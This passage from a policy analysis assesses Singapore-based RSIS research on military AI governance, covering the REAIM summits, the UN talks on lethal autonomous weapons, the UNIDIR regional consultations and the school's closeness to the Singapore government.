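Their one example of LAWS in use, an American one-way attack drone used against Iran in February 2026, is also doubtful. They describe the drone as navigating autonomously to a target and exploding on impact, but a weapon that finds its own way to a target chosen by a person would not meet the expert group's working definition.

### The case for Southeast Asian states to speak up

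In *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, Liu (2025) argued in December that this definition could cover weapons the region already has. Vietnamese frigates carry an automatic close-range system for shooting down incoming missiles. Indonesia and Malaysia have shown interest in loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before crashing into a target. If these governments stay out of the talks, she wrote, others, including countries that manufacture weapons, will write the definition for them.

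Only Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore had joined the convention. Vietnam had signed but not ratified it, and Thailand attended as an observer. Liu recommended that more states join, or at least observe, but conceded that joining takes time. According to Stanciuc, Russia kept observers, including the European Union, out of the November conference, which strengthened Liu's case for full membership.

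Liu's account of the region's positions also shows that counting signatures is an imperfect way to measure support for a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The Philippines supports a binding instrument but did not join the statement. Liu suggests that it may have disliked the wording, or that its delegates had too little time to consult their capital. Singapore joined Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and others in a more cautious statement on next steps. Thailand joined the call for negotiations soon after a border conflict with Cambodia in which armed drones caused damage. Liu links the two events but cites no Thai official who makes that connection.

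### AI that advises instead of firing

In *Military AI Governance: Moving Beyond Autonomous Weapon Systems* (RSIS, June 2024), Liu argued that even a perfect definition of LAWS would leave out much of what militaries do with AI. She thought the image of "killer robots" had drawn attention away from decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend targets but leave the decision to a person.

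Liu's main example was Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used in Gaza to estimate the likelihood that someone belonged to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it did not select and attack anyone by itself, but critics alleged that its operators were little more than a "rubber stamp" and that many civilians died as a result. Liu also gave the opposing argument, that such software could help commanders obey the law by estimating the likely harm to civilians and finding a less destructive way to attack.

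Liu suggested that responsibility is easier to assign when a human is in charge than when a weapon is autonomous. The allegations about Lavender expose a weakness in that argument, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds may be legally responsible without having made a real judgement. Liu recognised this danger and asked what quality of human involvement the law requires, but she did not propose a standard. She wanted Singapore to raise the issue at forums such as REAIM and to train policymakers in the legal risks. In a later policy note, Raska made a similar case for norms on command networks.

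### Working groups and the problem of enforcement

Harjani wants REAIM to spend less effort on declarations. In January 2025 he proposed working groups led by the five co-hosts (Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom). Under his proposal, contributions from endorsing states would allow the Global Commission to support the groups. In July 2026 he suggested that the groups write guidelines on specific issues. He also proposed creating a permanent forum for companies and expanding REAIM's regional consultations so that more states could build expertise.

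The forum would be a narrower version of the permanent dialogue mechanism that states had just left out of Pathways to Action. Harjani and Liu had attributed the omission to cost, but the July paper does not say who would pay for the forum.

A more basic objection is that the guidelines would be no more enforceable than the summit texts. Harjani acknowledged in January 2025 that enforceable limits are difficult to impose without binding agreements. The American record supports his point. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts, but its 2026 military AI strategy, as Ariga describes it, calls for deploying new frontier models within 30 days of public release and treats delay as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

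Harjani answers that a binding agreement may never come, so norms may be the only restraint available. Building capacity would also be useful with or without a treaty, since a state that cannot review its own weapons cannot comply with a treaty or with norms. Ariga would instead have American allies exert leverage by making access to shared computing, supply chains and joint projects conditional on common standards for testing and auditing. States that broke the rules would then lose access, but many of these allies depend on American software themselves and might hesitate to enforce the condition.

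### Forecasts and results

Harjani was largely right about the United States. In January 2025 he warned that the second Trump administration might abandon the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and he doubted that the United States would stay active in other forums. Washington had launched the declaration in 2023, and by then Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to have endorsed it. Harjani wrote in July 2026 that work on the declaration stopped when the administration changed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted for the 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing its 2025 successor. Harjani's July paper describes support for both resolutions as overwhelming but doesn't mention that the United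 States changed its vote.

His two papers also give different dates for the declaration's only plenary meeting, March 2024 in the January 2025 paper and November 2024 in the July 2026 paper. March is correct, since the later paper links to a news report from that month about the working groups formed at the meeting. The mistake does not affect his argument, but an outside referee might have caught it.

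Liu's forecasts for the Geneva talks have a mixed record. In October 2025 she thought the expert group would probably not reach consensus, and in March 2026 she and Harjani called full consensus unrealistic. However, Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states agreed on a text defining LAWS on 5 September 2026. The text is non-binding, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the campaigners complained that the text understated the group's progress but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that already considered the draft elements sufficient for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

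Liu was right that treaty negotiations would not begin in 2026. She had identified two obstacles, disagreement about the elements and about whether a binding instrument was needed. States agreed on enough of the elements to adopt a text in September, but in November they got stuck on whether they needed a binding instrument. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates met informally, according to Stanciuc.

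Large majorities could not change the outcome. In October 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Midway through the November conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument. The gap between those figures suggests that states voting for a resolution do not necessarily support a treaty.

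In February, Harjani and Liu treated a fourth REAIM summit as an open question. On 19 June, Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani expects the UN talks in the autumn to shape the summit's agenda. The summit will be the first test of whether states want the working groups he has proposed.

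## Consultations with officials and ties to the Singapore government

Harjani and Liu often have to infer a government's motives from its votes, but officials sometimes explain those motives at closed meetings. The Military Transformations Programme worked with MINDEF to help organise two such meetings in Singapore, in February 2024 and February 2025. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), wrote the main public reports on the discussions.

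### The REAIM consultation of February 2024

MINDEF hosted the first meeting on 26 and 27 February 2024, in partnership with the Netherlands and South Korea, to prepare for the Seoul summit. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) records that the programme organised it with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, and that defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries took part. China and India sent representatives, according to a speech by Singapore's then defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, on MINDEF's website (2024).

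The centre began the Singapore meeting with a day of forecasting exercises. There and at three later meetings in other regions, the exercises covered problems such as buying surveillance AI from a foreign supplier and making military decisions quickly in a crisis. Officials then compared national policies and discussed how international humanitarian law applies to military AI.

Afina (2024) reports in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* that Asian governments were interested in AI largely for use at sea. They wanted to monitor their maritime borders and saw a use for autonomous functions because communication links often fail far from shore. A drone boat that loses contact with its operator has to stop, turn back or carry on by itself.

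The same conditions led Asian states to insist on acceptance tests, in which buyers check a system in their own environment before putting it into service. Software trained on shipping in the North Sea, for example, might misread a fleet of wooden fishing boats. Asian states also wanted realistic ways to monitor and enforce any rules, with advice from technical experts, whereas the REAIM texts are voluntary.

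They disagreed about which risks matter most. Some were mainly worried about "malicious" actors getting hold of the technology, some about harm to civilians, and others about nuclear and regional stability. "Grey zone" conflict, hostile acts such as cyber operations that fall short of war, was also a prominent topic in Singapore. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it might not cover a clash between a drone and a fishing militia.

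### The autonomous weapons consultation of February 2025

A year later, the programme, MINDEF and UNIDIR held a three-day meeting on how international humanitarian law applies to LAWS. It was the last of four regional meetings, after those in The Hague, Brasília and Pretoria. Defence, legal and foreign affairs officials from 16 countries attended, according to RSIS's *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025). In her keynote address, Singaporean ambassador Rena Lee drew on her work on the treaty protecting marine life in the high seas to argue that states can still agree on contested technical subjects.

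The first day consisted of panels on the technology, the law and existing efforts to regulate LAWS. On the second, participants worked through four scenarios, some on land and some at sea. They asked whether each use of a weapon would be legal, who would be accountable and how closely a human should supervise it. They also considered safeguards, such as designing weapons to deactivate or destroy themselves. On the third day, they discussed how to characterise LAWS, which measures would help forces obey the law, and what a document based on the consultations might contain.

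Afina (2025), in *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, combines the results of all four meetings. Participants discussed measures for each stage of an attack, including these:

| Stage | Legal duty | Measures discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Review whether the weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances | Put legal requirements into purchase contracts; train the system on data from the place where it will operate |
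| During an attack, including planning | Distinguish civilians from combatants; avoid excessive harm to civilians | Limit the weapon to a set area and time; keep checking the target and the system; keep a way to call off the attack |
| After an attack | Investigate suspected violations | Record who authorised what; suspend the weapon during an inquiry; repeat the legal review if its performance has changed |

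Local training data matters because the same sight can mean different things in different places. In some regions herders carry guns to protect their livestock, and a system trained elsewhere might mistake them for fighters.

Officials found it easier to discuss such measures than to agree on what the law means. Some thought LAWS could never comply with it, while others thought existing law was sufficient. A middle group wanted a binding treaty that would confirm existing prohibitions but allow systems that might help forces comply.

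None of the four meetings seriously discussed the duty to protect one's own civilians from enemy attacks, which includes keeping military sites away from densely populated areas where feasible. The gap is awkward because the consultation was held in Singapore, a city-state with little room to separate the two.

The regional format also brought in governments that have not joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which Afina considers one of the format's main benefits. Most Southeast Asian states had not joined at the time. A regional meeting lets these states test their views on LAWS but gives them no say in the Geneva group's decisions.

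Participants everywhere liked the scenarios and wanted more. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) describes a collection of LAWS scenarios that the institute published in July 2026 for governments to use in their own deliberations. The collection continues the method used at the Singapore meeting, but that alone does not show that the meeting shaped its contents.

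### Why governments had not endorsed REAIM texts

The REAIM organisers held another five regional consultations in 2025. South Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific one in Seoul on 20 and 21 May. At these meetings, governments explained why they had or had not endorsed the first two summit texts. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* lists their reasons without naming the governments.

Many of the reasons were bureaucratic. Some governments had no national policy on military AI to judge the text against. Others needed approval from several agencies, and a few said they had first seen the Seoul document at the summit. Organisers had sometimes invited two ministries of the same government separately, which caused friction between them. Some participants also thought the process was Western-led and might apply double standards.

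Governments at the 2025 consultations said they would give priority to the UN, particularly when they had little money or staff for international talks. Harjani and Liu rejected the idea that endorsements fell in 2026 because UN resolutions had drawn states away from REAIM. The governments' statements make that idea more plausible than Harjani and Liu allowed, but the statements came before the A Coruña summit, so they do not prove why any government declined to endorse its text.

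Afina also found that many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations. Some participants said the first two summit texts had helped them write national strategies or review weapons. A count of endorsements would miss those effects. However, South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, paid for the study, and the governments reporting benefits were describing their own work.

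### The standing dialogues

RSIS also takes part in several regular meetings that cover AI among many other subjects. One is the Digital Defence Symposium, which it has run with the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), an ASEAN centre that Singapore hosts. The July 2024 symposium drew more than 200 officials, academics and company experts from 22 countries, according to MINDEF's *ASEAN and International Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Evolving Cyber and Information* (2024). Benjamin Ang, the head of CENS, chaired a panel of officers from Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The ministry's account focuses on cyber threats and disinformation. By the fifth symposium, in July 2026, AI in military operations had become a prominent subject, as CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) shows.

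NADI, the network of defence institutes, has a more direct route to ministers. RSIS hosted a NADI meeting in November 2024 on how the ADMM could prevent conflicts. RSIS's *NADI Meeting on “Conflicts Affecting the Region”* mentions cyberattacks, disinformation and undersea cables but not AI. NADI held its meeting on AI in defence ten months later.

RSIS's annual programme for senior officers brought 43 officers and defence planners from 21 countries to Singapore in October 2024. Rajeev and colleagues report that Zaqy Mohamad, a minister of state for defence, said frameworks were needed to manage AI responsibly, and that a MINDEF colonel said the use of AI would be hard to control. Both remarks were brief. The programme's main aim is for officers to get to know one another, which might help in a crisis but is difficult to measure.

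The RSIS Trilateral Exchange brings together American and Chinese academics and officials each year, with Singapore also taking part. Its seventh edition ended on 27 August 2026. Devaraj (2026), in *RSIS must help Singapore stay one step ahead*, describes it as a place for frank discussion of their differences but does not say whether they discussed military AI. The participants would be well placed to discuss the subject, since neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest REAIM text.

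### Proposals for the ASEAN defence ministers

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in February 2025. It calls for building "collective AI knowledge and capacity" through existing bodies such as ACICE, and encourages the ADMM-Plus expert working groups to include AI in their work. The statement is not a code of conduct. Two months later, ISIS Malaysia pointed out that ASEAN had published guidelines on AI ethics for civilian uses in 2024 but had not begun a similar effort for military uses.

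In August 2025, IDSS research fellow Abdul Rahman (2025) suggested in *AI in Defence* that the ministers follow up by using existing ADMM bodies to monitor three risks: loss of human control, rules that lag behind the technology, and cyberattacks on the data and networks that AI needs. He also suggested that defence officials meet the ASEAN working group on civilian AI, which belongs to a separate, economic branch of the organisation.

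His more original proposals concern exercises. In a maritime exercise, ADMM-Plus forces could use AI to predict what a vessel will do and send sea drones to watch a large area. They could then use what they learned to draft confidence-building measures, including advance notice of drone flights near maritime borders and a regional minimum standard for human oversight.

The ASEAN Charter is an obstacle to these measures because it commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs and to decisions by consultation and consensus. A single government could easily treat the freedom its army gives to software as an internal affair and block a regional minimum, and neighbours would have no right to check compliance. Advance notice of drone flights is less intrusive, but states would need to agree where it applies, and several of them dispute their maritime borders. Joint exercises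 avoid most of these difficulties because participants need not reveal how they would use AI in war. Abdul Rahman says military AI should not violate the Charter's principles, but he does not discuss how they might limit his own proposals.

The ministers' statement came six months before Abdul Rahman's paper, so the paper could not have put AI on their agenda. The NADI meeting in September 2025 took place within weeks of the paper's publication, probably too soon for the paper to have prompted it. According to CNA, Singapore was preparing in July 2026, while the Philippines chaired ASEAN, to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise alongside the Digital Defence Symposium. Abdul Rahman favours this sort of practical cooperation, although a cyber exercise does not set limits on military AI.

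### Singapore's policy and the school's purpose

Singapore has had principles for defence AI since 2021, according to its Ministry of Defence. They cover accountability for what a system does, testing, protection against cyber and other attacks from the design stage onwards, and the risk that a system fails. They do not specify how much human control each weapon needs. Abroad, Singapore has supported voluntary norms. It helped host the Seoul summit, endorsed the summit's Blueprint and urged others to do the same. However, when 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons systems, Singapore joined a separate, more cautious group.

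The consultations supported Singapore's diplomacy as well as research. Ng said his ministry had "felt compelled" to host the 2024 meeting to keep up the momentum of the first REAIM summit. RSIS describes its part in the 2025 meeting as support for Track 1.5 and Track II dialogue, but a defence ministry co-organised the meeting and most of the people RSIS lists were officials.

Government figures also help run the school. Rajeev and colleagues list Peter Ho as a member of RSIS's Board of Governors and a senior adviser to a foresight centre in the Prime Minister's Office. Ong Keng Yong, a diplomat and former ASEAN secretary-general, was then the school's executive deputy chairman and the director of IDSS. Such appointments give the government some influence over the school's priorities, but they are not evidence that anyone interferes with individual papers.

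Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing said in a lecture on 22 September 2026, for the 30th anniversary of IDSS, that the government wants RSIS to give policymakers candid analysis and help Singapore stay one step ahead, according to Devaraj. Chan said that building this capability was the reason "we will support RSIS's growth and development". The school's independence depends partly on how much of its budget comes from the government and on what conditions, neither of which is clear from the pledge.

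Chan also wanted foreigners to trust RSIS as a place to make sense of the world. CNA's *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026) emphasises this part of the lecture. The two aims can conflict. Chan praised the Trilateral Exchange partly for offering a glimpse of American and Chinese thinking, and a Chinese official who knows this may say only what Beijing wants Singapore to hear. But the same official may attend because the Singapore government is listening.

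### How far RSIS authors depart from policy

The clearest disagreement is over the Blueprint. Ng told the Seoul summit that it provided "action-oriented guidelines" for responsible military AI, according to MINDEF. Four months later, Harjani faulted it for lacking implementation guidance and funding, a criticism that also applied to Singapore as a co-host. Raska likewise thought the armed forces' new drone training for recruits did not go far enough.

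Both men share the government's aims but criticise how it pursues them. Harjani wants voluntary norms to work better, and Raska wants the armed forces to adopt drones more boldly. A paper urging Singapore to join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate, or to give up a particular weapon, would be stronger evidence of independence. Agreement on aims doesn't prove pressure, since people who share a government's outlook may be more likely to work at a school like RSIS.

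Organising official meetings creates a subtler conflict of interest. In the same RSIS (2025) paper on the Blueprint, Harjani praised the 2024 consultations for giving smaller and poorer countries a voice and suggested making them permanent. His programme had helped organise the first of them, so he had a professional interest in seeing them continue. He may well be right, and the governments that spoke to Afina in 2025 also valued the meetings.

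The programme's closeness to the Singapore government gives it access that few university researchers have. Officials from 15 or 16 governments are more likely to accept an invitation from a defence ministry than from a think tank alone. The programme's researchers can hear which questions officials find difficult before they appear in a public statement, but readers benefit only if the researchers can publish what they learn.

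### What closed meetings can show

UNIDIR held the LAWS consultations under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Officials can therefore admit that their government lacks lawyers or has not made up its mind, but outsiders cannot tell whether an opinion came from China, Singapore or a visiting scholar.

Afina's 2024 report separates Asian views from those of other regions, so it is fairly good evidence that maritime security and acceptance tests mattered at the Singapore meeting. The 2025 report on LAWS mostly does not separate views by region. Participants in Singapore discussed weapons that deactivate themselves, which may have influenced the report's recommendation of fail-safe features that would let a commander cancel an attack, but officials in the other three cities could have made the same point. The idea also predates these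 meetings, since a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires certain mines to destroy or deactivate themselves.

Afina attended all ten REAIM consultations in 2024 and 2025, so her reports on them are first-hand accounts. Because she also wrote the report on LAWS, agreement among the three reports is not independent confirmation. The hosts chose whom to invite, and in 2025 a few governments asked how they had chosen.

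The consultations' influence on the final texts is even harder to establish. Afina writes that South Korea incorporated views from the 2024 consultations into the Blueprint, but the Blueprint's general commitments to international law and human responsibility could have come from any of the five meetings, or from none of them. Attendance also did not guarantee support, since China sent representatives to Singapore in February 2024 but declined to endorse the Blueprint that September.
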